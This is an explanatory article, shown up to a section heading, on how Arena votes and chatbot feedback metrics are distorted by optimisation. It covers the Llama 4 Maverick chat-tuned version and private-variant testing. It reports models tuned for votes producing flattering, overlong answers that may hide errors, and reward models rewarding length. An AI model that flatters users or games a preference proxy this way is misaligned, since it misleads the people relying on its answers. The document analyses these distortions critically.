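# How preference leaderboards and user-feedback metrics get distorted when AI developers optimise for them

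## How votes and user reactions become scores

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request, and companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT on these models. Developers can test whether a new model improves on the old one by giving it problems with known answers, such as exam questions or programming tasks. But much of what people ask a chatbot for, such as a condolence letter or a holiday plan, can't be marked right or wrong. Developers therefore also collect evidence of which answers people prefer, and they use it to rank models, train them and choose which version to release. Once developers work to raise a measure of preference, it can go up while the model gets no more capable, or while it gets worse for the people who use it.

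On a preference leaderboard, members of the public compare answers from different companies' models, and their votes produce a public ranking. For product metrics, a company records how users react to its own chatbot.

### One battle on Arena

The best-known preference leaderboard is Arena, a free website that opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. University researchers working as LMSYS founded it, and a company now runs it. The founders describe their method in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024).

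Arena collects votes through battles between two models. A visitor types a request (a prompt), such as one for a polite email to a landlord about a broken boiler. Arena picks two models, sends them the prompt, and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation with both until one looks better, and then votes for A or for B. Two further buttons let the visitor declare a tie or mark both answers as bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible do not count towards the ranking. Chiang and colleagues also used keywords to filter out conversations that mention a model or its maker.

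Arena does not ask voters for their reasons. A vote for B counts the same whether the visitor chose it because its email got the tenant's rights correct, because it was longer, or because it opened with a compliment. Some votes are probably arbitrary. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. Model A won 35.8% of them and Model B 36.7%, and the remaining 27.5% were ties or "both are bad". The data included more than a thousand prompts that were only a greeting, such as "hi there". The two answers to these often barely differed, but voters still picked a winner in 79% of the battles. Arbitrary choices do little harm if they are spread evenly across models, but they do more if one model's more cheerful greeting attracts votes.

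Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. Asking people to compare answers instead of grading them is also reasonable, because a large crowd will never share one grading standard. A crowd's standard also changes over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed about 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed over that time. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. People became harder to please but kept preferring the same models. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

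### From votes to an Arena score

The simplest ranking, by share of battles won, ignores the strength of each model's opponents, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical audit of Arena. A mediocre model that mostly met weak opponents could outrank a good model that mostly met strong ones.

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength. The difference between two strengths sets the chance that one competitor beats the other. On Arena's scale, with s_A and s_B as the scores of models A and B, the formula is

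P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_A − s_B)/400))

If A is 50 points above B, the exponent is −50/400, or −0.125. Ten to that power is about 0.75, so A should win 1/(1 + 0.75), or about 57%, of its decisive battles against B.

| Gap in Arena score | Expected win rate of the higher model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 1,000 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so a score of 1,300 is meaningful only when compared with another score.

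The gaps at the top of the table tend to be small. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published code behind Arena's scores, included a sample ranking based on votes cast in 2025. The leader had 1,124 points and the model in tenth place had 1,061, so by the formula the leader would win about 59% of battles between them. The models in fourth to seventh place were within five points of one another, a difference of less than one win per hundred battles. With gaps this small, a developer can climb several places by slightly increasing its model's share of votes.

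The constants 10 and 400 come from chess ratings. Chiang and colleagues write the same curve with e in place of 10, and a conversion then puts the strengths on the chess-like scale. Descriptions of that conversion differ slightly. In a technical post on an extended version of the model, Arena describes multiplying the strengths by 400 and adding 1,000. Taken literally, this means that a 100-point lead gives the higher-rated model only a 56% chance of winning. The blogger realcwl, who worked through the calculation, gives the base-10 version, which is also the usual chess convention and the one the figures here follow.

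To find the strengths, a computer searches for the set of numbers under which the votes that people actually cast would have been most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Arena had at first used Elo, the chess system, which updates a player's rating after every game and so gives recent games more weight. In a post announcing the change of method, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the team explained that it had the full history of battles to hand and that most models, unlike chess players, do not improve with practice. The new method therefore assumes that each model's strength is fixed. That assumption needs some care, since companies can change a model without changing its name. LMSYS had been pooling the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, and when it separated them, one came out at 1,201 points and its successor at 1,152. (LMSYS thought the voters might have changed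 over the period as well.)

Singh and colleagues list three further conditions for taking the scores at face value. One is unbiased sampling, which means that the battles counted must be representative of the model's general performance. Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others, and it corrects for this by giving less weight to battles between pairs that were more likely to appear. This weighting adjusts for uneven scheduling, but not for the bias that arises when a developer tests many private versions and publishes the best one's score.

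The formula also requires preferences to be transitive. If A stands 100 points above B, and B 100 above C, the formula puts A 200 points above C and predicts a 76% win rate, even if A and C have never been compared. Real preferences can be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, or depend on the task. If one model writes better code and another writes better jokes, a single score for each is an average over whatever people happened to ask. Jung and colleagues found that rankings shift from one kind of prompt to another, and that about 30% of the prompts in their data concerned programming. Chiang and colleagues note that the margins of error around the scores can remain valid even where the Bradley-Terry model is not exactly true. But the margins then apply to the best single-number summary of the votes, which may describe some match-ups badly.

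The comparisons must also form one connected network. If Chinese and American models were each compared only with models from their own country, the two groups could not be placed on a common scale, even if every vote were honest.

Finally, scores are subject to sampling error. Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model enters the public table, and most models get more. With 1,000 votes, a score has a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, enough to span several ranks. Arena therefore shows each model's rank alongside the best and worst ranks it could hold given all the models' margins.

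Developers have reason to care about votes beyond the publicity, because a vote that measures one model can also help guide the development of the next. Arena says in *How It Works* that it shares some user feedback with the companies that build the models, and it has claimed elsewhere that users' preferences already affect how developers train models and which ones they release.

### What a company learns from its own users

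A company with a popular chatbot can collect far more reactions from its own users than a public website can. The most direct are thumbs data, the clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. Clicking is optional, so the data come from the minority of users who bother. Users also tend to click before they know how the answer worked out. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to tax advice, for example, has usually not yet filed the tax return.

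Developers can use thumbs data in training by turning it into a reward signal, a number that training is designed to increase. They train a separate model, called a reward model, on a large set of answers and the clicks they received, so that it can predict from a prompt and an answer how a user would react. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores each one, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a reward signal from thumbs data in its GPT-4o update of April 2025. Developers can also train a reward model on votes between two answers. They commonly fit it with the same Bradley-Terry formula, but with strengths for individual answers instead of whole chatbots.

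In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns live users to the current version of its chatbot or to a candidate, then compares how often the two groups click thumbs-up, how many messages they send, and whether they come back. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the version. Suppose that 100,000 people use each version, and that 40.0% of those using the current one return the following week, against 40.6% of those using the candidate. A gap that large would arise by luck less than one time in a hundred, so the company can be fairly sure that the candidate brings more people back. Companies typically run A/B tests late, when the candidate is finished and they have to decide whether to release it.

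Retention, the share of users who come back after a given time, is the outcome in that example, and companies also track it from month to month for the whole product. It is the least direct of these measures. A person may return because yesterday's answer was useful, out of habit, because they enjoy the chatbot's company, or because yesterday's answer was wrong and they still need to finish the job. Developers do not usually train a model on retention answer by answer, since a return next week is hard to trace to any particular sentence. Instead, retention affects the model when people choose to keep the versions that score well.

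Arena voters compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, whereas users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down know whose product they are using and judge one answer alone. Chen and colleagues found that the rate of "both are bad" votes in Arena drifted over time, so a falling thumbs-up rate may reflect users' rising standards rather than a worse model. Their evidence comes only from Arena, however, and thumbs ratings may drift at a different pace. An A/B test avoids this problem because both groups judge in the same week, by the same rising standard.

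### Goodhart's law

All of these numbers are proxies, measurable stand-ins for the quality a developer cares about. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

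That sentence describes an outcome but not how it happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

- Regressional: whoever picks the top scorer on an imperfect measure picks partly for the error in it, as when the pupil with the best mark in one exam turns out to have been good at the subject and also lucky with the questions.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds over the ordinary range can fail far outside it, as when a wind gauge that is accurate on most days reads too low in a storm beyond its design limits.
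- Causal: pushing up the measure by a route that bypasses the goal leaves the goal where it was, as when a teacher raises the grades in the register and no pupil has learned anything more.
- Adversarial: people with aims of their own find out what the measure is and exploit it, as in the story (perhaps only a story) that the authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

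Manheim and Garrabrant add that the mechanisms often occur together, and with chatbots they can be hard to tell apart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example involving answer length. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may come to use length as a sign of quality. A chatbot trained against that reward model then writes longer answers that contain no more information, through the causal mechanism. A developer who merely picked the highest-rated of several finished models could end up with much the same verbosity through the regressional mechanism.

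### Ten candidates, one winner

A small calculation shows how much selection alone can affect scores. In this example, a developer has ten candidate versions of a model and releases the one with the highest Arena score. Each candidate's score is the sum of its real quality and its surface appeal (tone, layout, friendliness). Quality and appeal vary independently and are normally distributed across candidates, with standard deviations of 10 points for quality and 20 for appeal. There are enough votes to measure every score exactly.

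The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 10² + 20² = 500 and a standard deviation of about 22.4. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected lead over the average candidate is 1.54 × 22.4, or about 34 points. Quality accounts for one fifth of the variance (100 of 500) and, because the distributions are normal, for one fifth of that lead, or about 7 points. Appeal accounts for the other 27 or so.

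The released model beats an average candidate about 55% of the time, but its advantage in quality alone would have given it a win rate of 51%. A developer who could see quality directly, and chose a model on that basis, would have gained about 15 points of quality.

More votes would not remove the winner's extra 20 points. If the points had come from luck in the voting, the winner would lose them in a new round of battles, but they come from voters' liking for its tone, which is stable. Arena tries to remove part of this effect with style control, a statistical correction for length and formatting.

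Still, this is a mild case. The score rises five times as much as quality, but quality does rise, and it rises further with more candidates. The best of a hundred would be up about 56 points in score and 11 in quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds that Goodhart's law is weak when errors are normally distributed. The result is different when the error has heavy tails, meaning that enormous values are rare but not negligible. If the gap between measure and goal follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's own, then among the very top scorers a higher score goes with lower quality. In the example, a few candidates would appeal to voters far more than their quality warranted, and choosing the top score would select them.

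Quality can also fall without any outliers, if appeal comes at its expense. Suppose the correlation between appeal and quality is −0.6, so that the more appealing candidates tend to be less accurate. The same calculation then puts the highest-scoring of ten candidates about 25 points above the average in score and about 2 points below it in quality. With these spreads, selecting on votes still improves the model a little if the correlation is weaker than −0.5, but if it is stronger, the most popular candidate is worse, on average, than one picked at random.

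Nobody can work out that correlation from the votes. The example also defined tone and layout as "surface appeal", separate from quality, but in real cases that separation is an open question. A clear layout helps people find what they need, and a patient tone may be most of what a nervous beginner wants from a tutor. In the slides for a talk on Arena, Chiang and colleagues call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric", and for many requests it is hard to say what else would count. But the same friendliness in an answer about chest pain could win the vote and lead the reader to go back to bed instead of getting medical help. When a model's preference score rises, which part of the rise is an improvement for its users, and which part is a distortion?

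## Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025: one version ranked, another released

Meta develops a family of language models called Llama and lets people download them. On 5 April 2025 it released Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), claimed that Maverick offered the best ratio of performance to cost in its class and cited an Arena score of 1,417. That score ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

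Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, which was different from the released model and which nobody outside Meta could download. In fine print elsewhere in its launch materials, Meta described this version as "optimized for conversationality". TechCrunch first reported the phrase, according to a passage from The Verge that Tsai quotes in *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*.

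The qualification was easy to miss. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (2025), the software developer and blogger Willison first reported that Maverick was in second place, then added a correction when he realised that he had overlooked the qualification in the announcement. Other people noticed because Maverick's answers on other services were quite unlike those on Arena, even with the standing instructions that Meta recommended. In Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the experimental version's character "juvenile" and the released one "quite smart", with a reasonable tone. He thought Meta had slighted Llama's users by basing its marketing on a model it was not giving them.

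Arena responded on 8 April by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with their prompts, answers and votes, and promising to rank the downloadable version as well (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, according to an update to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

The released version's score is less well documented than its rank. The figure in circulation at the time was about 1,273, which would put it 144 points behind the experimental version. By the Bradley-Terry formula,

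P(experimental beats released) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−144/400)) ≈ 0.70

so the experimental version should win about 70% of decisive battles between the two. This is a prediction from two scores, not a count of real battles between the versions.

If the figure of 1,273 is right, the gap in score between the two versions was more than twice the distance between first and tenth place in Arena's sample ranking from 2025, and far too large to be due to chance in the voting. The fall of 30 places still makes the gap sound larger than it was. The Decoder warned that the differences in score between models on the leaderboard are often marginal, and this fall works out at about five points a place.

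### What the voters saw

The published battles let outsiders read the answers that had put the experimental version in second place. The Decoder found them consistently longer and more heavily formatted than other models' answers, with frequent emoticons. A reader commenting on the blog of Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, complained that nearly every answer opened with praise such as "That's a very insightful question!" and that simple questions often got replies of 1,000 words or more. The reader also suspected that the length helped to hide mistakes, since a voter may overlook a wrong sum in a long text. The FastML blog post *llama 4 smells bad* describes an answer that used family reunions to explain a calculation inside language models, and reports that the model also made things up. These examples come from critics, who tend to pick the worst answers.

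In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared the two versions more systematically. They took the experimental version's published answers and had the released version respond to the same prompts. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. The researchers report a "strength" for each trait, which in this comparison is the share of prompts on which the experimental version showed more of the trait, minus the share on which the released version did. Prompts without a clear verdict count towards neither share. A strength of 1 means that the experimental version showed more of the trait every time, and −1 that the released version did.

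| Trait | Strength in the experimental version |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| Uses more personal pronouns (I, we, you) | 0.94 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

A strength of 0.97 means that the experimental version was the wordier of the two on at least 97% of prompts. It doesn't measure how much wordier. Differences this consistent are hard to attribute to chance or to services misconfiguring the released model. They also match what voters were known to like. In a sample of Arena votes from the summer of 2024, Findeis and colleagues found that structured formatting and length were the two traits most strongly associated with winning.

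Most of the traits in the table are matters of taste, but following the requested format is closer to a skill. The released version more often did this better, so the version voters preferred was weaker in at least one useful way. The difference is small, and most prompts do not ask for a particular format.

The Decoder reported that the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth under Arena's style control, which corrects for length and formatting. Length and formatting therefore account for some of its success. It may have stayed near the top because its answers were good, or because of its enthusiastic tone, which style control does not correct for. The experimental version was almost always more enthusiastic than the released one.

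### Test results for only one version

Lambert suspected that the tuning had weakened some of the experimental version's abilities. He wrote in Interconnects that many earlier open models had been tuned for Arena in ways that weakened skills such as mathematics and programming. Checking this for Maverick would require giving both versions the same tests, but outsiders could download only one of them. No such comparison appears to be public.

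The released version's results were respectable. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, gave it 49 points on an index of seven tests, later revised to 50. According to The Decoder, the original score put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet but behind a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which led with 53. *Llama 4 Maverick*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, ranks it 15th on a capability index among the 101 models Epoch AI was tracking at the time of release. But it did badly with long texts. On the website Fiction.live's reading-comprehension test, which uses stories with many layers of plot, its accuracy was 28.1% with texts of 120,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

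The released version's rank of 32nd on Arena is therefore a poor guide to its capabilities. The same leaderboard ranked Qwen 2.5, an older model, above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which many people were using for serious work. We also can't infer anything definite about the experimental version from the released version's test results. The experimental version may have been equally capable and more talkative, or it may have lost some accuracy in the tuning. Findeis and colleagues collected both versions' replies to the same prompts, so someone could partly check this by marking the replies to prompts that have a definite answer.

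Even without that check, the episode shows that a version tuned for conversation ranked far above its sibling. The score was a misleading guide to the downloadable version whether or not the voters judged well. If the experimental version really was the better chatbot, and its warmth and detailed explanations helped people, then 1,417 was a fair score for that version only. A business that chose Maverick for its customer-service line because of the score would still have installed the model ranked 32nd. If voters were instead impressed by length and flattery, the score also overstated how good the experimental version was.

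### Meta's explanation and LeCun's account

When The Verge asked about the discrepancy, Meta replied that it experiments with many kinds of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* calls this reply somewhat evasive. It also notes in Meta's favour that Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had entered the model under an accurate name, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental".

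Meta was not alone in entering unfinished models. FastML estimated that about half of the models on the leaderboard had labels such as "experimental" or "preview". This is a weaker defence of Meta than it seems, because a preview may simply be an early copy of the model that the company later releases. Readers who see the label "experimental" also learn only that a model is unfinished, not that its maker has tuned it to win votes. Arena made much the same complaint in its statement, saying that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that the company should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

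Some critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on the questions from standard tests, which would have let the models memorise the answers. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, replied that this was "simply not true" and that "we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality users were seeing to services that had not yet finished setting up the models.

There was probably some truth in this. When Willison asked Scout, the smaller model, to summarise a discussion, one service returned pages of repeated phrases, and he suspected a broken installation. Scoring rules also affected results. Artificial Analysis raised Scout's score from 36 to 43 after deciding to accept multiple-choice answers worded as "The best answer is A", although Maverick gained only one point from the change. But a faulty installation can't explain why Maverick's Arena score didn't apply to the version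 people could download, since Meta had entered a different model.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a blunter account as he was leaving to found a start-up, in a Financial Times interview that other outlets reported in January 2026. "Results were fudged a little bit", he said, as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He added that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lost confidence in everyone involved and "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization", as quoted by Small (2026) in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*.

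LeCun's remarks fit the Arena episode and suggest that the practice went beyond it. However, he was speaking of benchmarks in general, and he doesn't say in the quoted remarks which model Meta used for which test. He was also on poor terms with the company's new AI leadership, as the title of Small's article indicates. His account is good evidence that a senior person at Meta considered the launch results misleading, but it doesn't show how Meta tuned the experimental version or whether anyone there had compared its abilities with those of the released version.

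### The rule that tested and released models must match

In its statement of 8 April, Arena promised to update its policies so that the confusion would not happen again. Its current rules require the released model to match the tested one, at least for models that enter the leaderboard before release. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, includes this requirement both in the version last updated on 30 April 2026 and in a later, undated one.

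To get a leaderboard score for such a model, a developer must publicly commit to making it available within two weeks and confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If Arena finds that the two differ, it removes the model until it can re-evaluate it under the policy. The developer must also keep the model accessible for at least 30 days. Under these rules, Meta would have had to promise to release the experimental Maverick to get a public score for it, and Arena would have delisted it when a different model came out.

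A model can be listed without the written confirmation if anyone can download it, if developers can connect their own software to it, or if it runs in a public chat service. A company could therefore release a chat-tuned version as a separate product, enter it on Arena, and use its score to advertise a whole family of models. The policy ensures that the public can get the ranked model, but most of the company's customers may be using another one.

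Two copies of the same model can also behave differently if they receive different system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's first message. Arena's April 2026 policy let developers choose the system prompt for a public model. A developer could use it to ask for longer or warmer answers without altering the model. Arena dropped the sentence about system prompts from the later version of the policy but did not add a ban.

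*The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a technical overview of the models, relies mainly on Meta's published test results for the downloadable files. It advises anyone citing an outside leaderboard to check that the ranked system is exactly the one released.

That check would not show how many other versions the developer had tried first. Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena in the run-up to the Llama 4 launch. The policy still allows developers to test several versions of a model before making any public.

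## Testing many private versions and publishing the best

The figure of 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, in which Singh and colleagues analysed records of 2 million Arena battles. Their audit covers 243 models from 42 developers on the leaderboard between January 2024 and April 2025. A private variant is an unreleased version of a model that Arena shows to voters under a code name; Meta's included "goose", "jerky" and "deep-inertia". Arena gives each variant's score to the developer but not to the public. The developer can then release the highest-scoring variant without disclosing the others.

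Several of the audit's authors work for Cohere, whose language models compete on Arena with those of the developers the audit criticises. They disclose this, along with the complaint that started the project. They thought Cohere's model Aya Expanse was appearing in too few battles, and when they asked Arena's organisers about it in November 2024, they learned that some competitors were privately testing several variants. Cohere therefore had a reason to find fault with the leaderboard. It also had data about its own models that an outsider would not have had, and it could enter test models.

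### Counting models without public names

Arena leaves private battles out of the data it releases, so Singh and colleagues had to find the variants by visiting the site. Between January and March 2025 their script started about 150 battles a day and asked both models "Who are you?" Most models answer that question by naming their maker. The script then asked something trivial, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. (Arena filters out such conversations, so the visits should not have affected the rankings.)

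The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon in 5,864 battles. Arena's separate leaderboard for models that can read images had another 16 from Meta. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

These counts are estimates, because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. Some of Arena's own private models answered that they were ChatGPT. The researchers could not identify the makers of another 14 models, and their script may not have encountered every variant. They also note that the three months included the run-up to Llama 4, when Meta had more to test than usual. Still, Arena did not dispute the number of Meta's variants in its published reply, though it disputed many of the audit's other claims.

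Developers may have been testing several private versions at once before the period covered by the count. Google's Gemini took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o overtook it on 20 November, and another version of Gemini regained first place a day later. Singh and colleagues think a developer could hardly respond that quickly without testing several versions at once. That is a reasonable guess, though Google could also have had its next release ready.

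### Why the best of several scores is too high

If a developer enters several identical copies of a model, their scores will scatter around the model's true strength because different visitors vote on each copy, using different prompts. The highest score is probably above the true strength by chance. Similarly, one die shows 3.5 on average, but the higher of two dice averages about 4.5.

The audit includes a short proof that this happens with any kind of random error. Let F(x) be the chance that a single score is x or lower. If the developer has N independent scores, the chance that all of them are x or lower is F(x) multiplied by itself N times, or F(x)^N. Whenever F(x) lies between 0 and 1, F(x)^N is smaller than F(x), so the best score has a better chance of exceeding x than a single score has. Adding up the difference over all values of x gives the average advantage:

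E[best of N] − E[single score] = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx > 0

The result holds for two or more scores with any random variation. But it gives only the direction of the error, not its size, and a bias of half a point would hardly matter.

The gain from publishing the best of many versions depends on how much scores vary by chance. When a model wins about half its battles, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the random error) is about 347/√n points for n votes, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so a developer who entered 27 identical models and published the best score would gain about 13 points from luck alone. That gain corresponds to an expected win rate of only 52% against the model's own copies, but the leading models are so close together that 13 points could move a model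 up several places.

### Cohere's two live tests

In March 2025 Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena itself. They entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that the copies were identical. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists for release.

| Entries | Higher score | Lower score | Gap | Models ranked in between |
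|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1069 (±19/23) | 1052 (±21/22) | 17 | 4 |
| Different versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1097 (±29/25) | 1059 (±18/23) | 38 | 9 |

The numbers in brackets are the margins of error on either side of each score. Arena complained that the researchers had at first left them out, although Arena had supplied them. It also pointed out that the ranges for the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary statistical noise.

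That is true, but it doesn't contradict the point of the test, since nobody claimed that one copy was better than the other. If these are the usual 95% margins, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical entries would differ by 12 points on average. A gap of 17 is unremarkable, yet it put four other models between the copies. Readers who look only at the ranks would have taken one copy for a clearly better model.

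The 38-point gap between the two larger models is harder to attribute to chance. Two equally good models with these margins of error would end up that far apart only about 3% of the time, so Arena's voters probably did prefer one version. But the researchers describe the two scores as "the extreme ends of the scores obtained". If they picked the widest gap from several readings, chance could more easily have produced it. We also can't tell from a single pair of models how much variants usually differ.

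### A gain of 100 points, 50 or 11

Singh and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate the gain from testing larger numbers of variants. The second version of their paper reports the result inconsistently. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text and an appendix give about 50 points from 20. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because testing more variants should raise the expected maximum. The larger figure may be left over from the first version, since Arena had already disputed a claim of "100+ points" in its reply.

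Singh and colleagues later presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Their conference abstract gives no figure for the gain and no longer names Meta, referring only to "one provider" with 27 variants. The conference slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues show the live tests and a simulation of two competing developers, but they don't report a gain of 50 or 100 points either. Neither number should be quoted as a measured effect of private testing.

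Arena mainly objected to how the researchers had produced the number. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes the simulation as drawing scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,200 and a variance the researchers had chosen. The more widely the scores vary, the higher the best of them will be, so the choice of variance determines the answer. The paper's second version describes simulating individual battles and fitting the Bradley-Terry model to them, which meets part of the objection, but the researchers still had to assume how much the variants differ in strength.

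If the variants' scores are normally distributed, a gain of 50 points from publishing the best of 20 implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. A gain of 100 from the best of 10 implies about 65, which is slightly more than the distance between first and tenth place in Arena's sample ranking. The two versions of Maverick seem to have been even further apart, so such differences are possible, but it is a lot to assume that a developer's candidates typically vary this much.

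Arena ran its own simulation, starting from real battles and entering the same model many times. It found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which it called "an order of magnitude less than claimed". According to the technical note, the bias depends on the logarithm of the number of variants, shrinks as the number of battles rises, and is tiny with at most 50 variants and at least 3,000 battles.

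Singh and colleagues answered in an appendix, where they treat identical and different variants separately. For N identical variants they estimate the bias as

bias ≈ standard error × √(2 ln N)

which comes to 17.7 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. This formula is really an upper limit, and at these numbers it overshoots by about a quarter. The exact average for 50 normal draws gives 14 points. So for identical models, the two sides are arguing about 11 points against 14 or 18, which is hardly a dispute at all.

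However, Cohere's researchers think the case of identical variants is unrealistic. Developers have little reason to test 50 copies of one model, so they test versions with different training data or settings, and voters do prefer some of these to others. If the variants' true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points, the gain from testing 50 of them is about 56 points according to the appendix (the exact calculation gives 47), and collecting more votes would not eliminate it.

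### Luck and real differences

The two sides are therefore estimating different quantities. Suppose again that a developer tests 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, but that their true strengths now have a standard deviation of 20 points. The variances from real differences and from luck add up:

20² + 6.3² ≈ 440

The standard deviation is the square root of 440, or about 21 points, so the best of 27 variants should score 2.0 times that, or 42 points, above the average. Luck accounts for 40 of the 440 units of variance, and so for about 9% of the gain, or about 4 points. The other 38 points are a real advantage with Arena's voters.

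| Standard deviation of true strengths | Expected gain from best of 27 | Part due to luck | Part due to real differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical models) | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 10 | 24 | 7 | 17 |
| 20 | 42 | 4 | 38 |
| 40 | 81 | 2 | 79 |

As the variants differ more, the total gain rises and the part due to luck falls, because a high score is more likely to belong to a strong variant. Arena is right that luck contributes little. Singh and colleagues correctly argue that private testing can raise a published score by far more than 11 points, but they overstate the bias by counting the whole increase, since most of it would remain in a completely new round of votes. The technical note makes the same objection and adds that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job!"

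Nobody outside Arena and the developers can tell which row of the table is closest to the truth. Arena has the scores of all the private variants, and it could settle much of the argument by publishing how much the scores varied among each developer's variants, even without naming the variants.

A contest between developers can be unfair even when their published models really differ in strength. Singh and colleagues simulated two developers, one with slightly weaker models on average. The weaker developer ranked higher when it tested several variants and published the best, while the stronger one entered a single model. That ranking could be accurate for the two published models, but a reader who used it to judge the developers' general ability would get the order backwards.

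Arena denies giving anyone special treatment. It says every developer may submit as many variants as Arena's system can handle, and that larger laboratories test more because they build more. It also says its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues list six for Cohere, including two on the image leaderboard, and say Cohere had never tested privately before their study period.

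Cohere was evidently allowed to take part once it knew to ask. But in the same reply Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that the old policy had not been clear. Developers who didn't know of the option couldn't use it. Even under the same rules, a company that can afford to train 27 variants gains more from testing than a university group that can afford only two.

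### When voters really do prefer the winner

More votes would confirm the 38 points in the example, but whether they reflect a better model depends on why voters preferred it. Under the invented proportions in the earlier ten-candidate example, only about 8 of the 38 points would come from better quality. The real share could be much higher or lower.

In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena said that if testing before release "helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing." This is a fair defence when a developer is choosing between two versions that differ only in how clearly they explain things, because voters are good judges of clarity.

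But variants usually differ in more than one way. Singh and colleagues describe how a developer typically finishes a project with several candidates, each better at some tasks and worse at others, so choosing one is a compromise. A clear lead on Arena can decide the choice. If the leading candidate is livelier in conversation but less accurate on medical questions, a developer who chooses it for its lead picks the less reliable model, even though the score accurately reflects the votes.

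Developers also face financial pressure to rank highly. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were now using these scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment. Measuring how often this pressure leads developers to choose worse models would require each variant's votes and its results on other tests, and only the developers have both.

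### Uneven battles and disappearing models

The audit also covers two decisions that Arena makes itself: how often each model appears in battles, and when to retire it.

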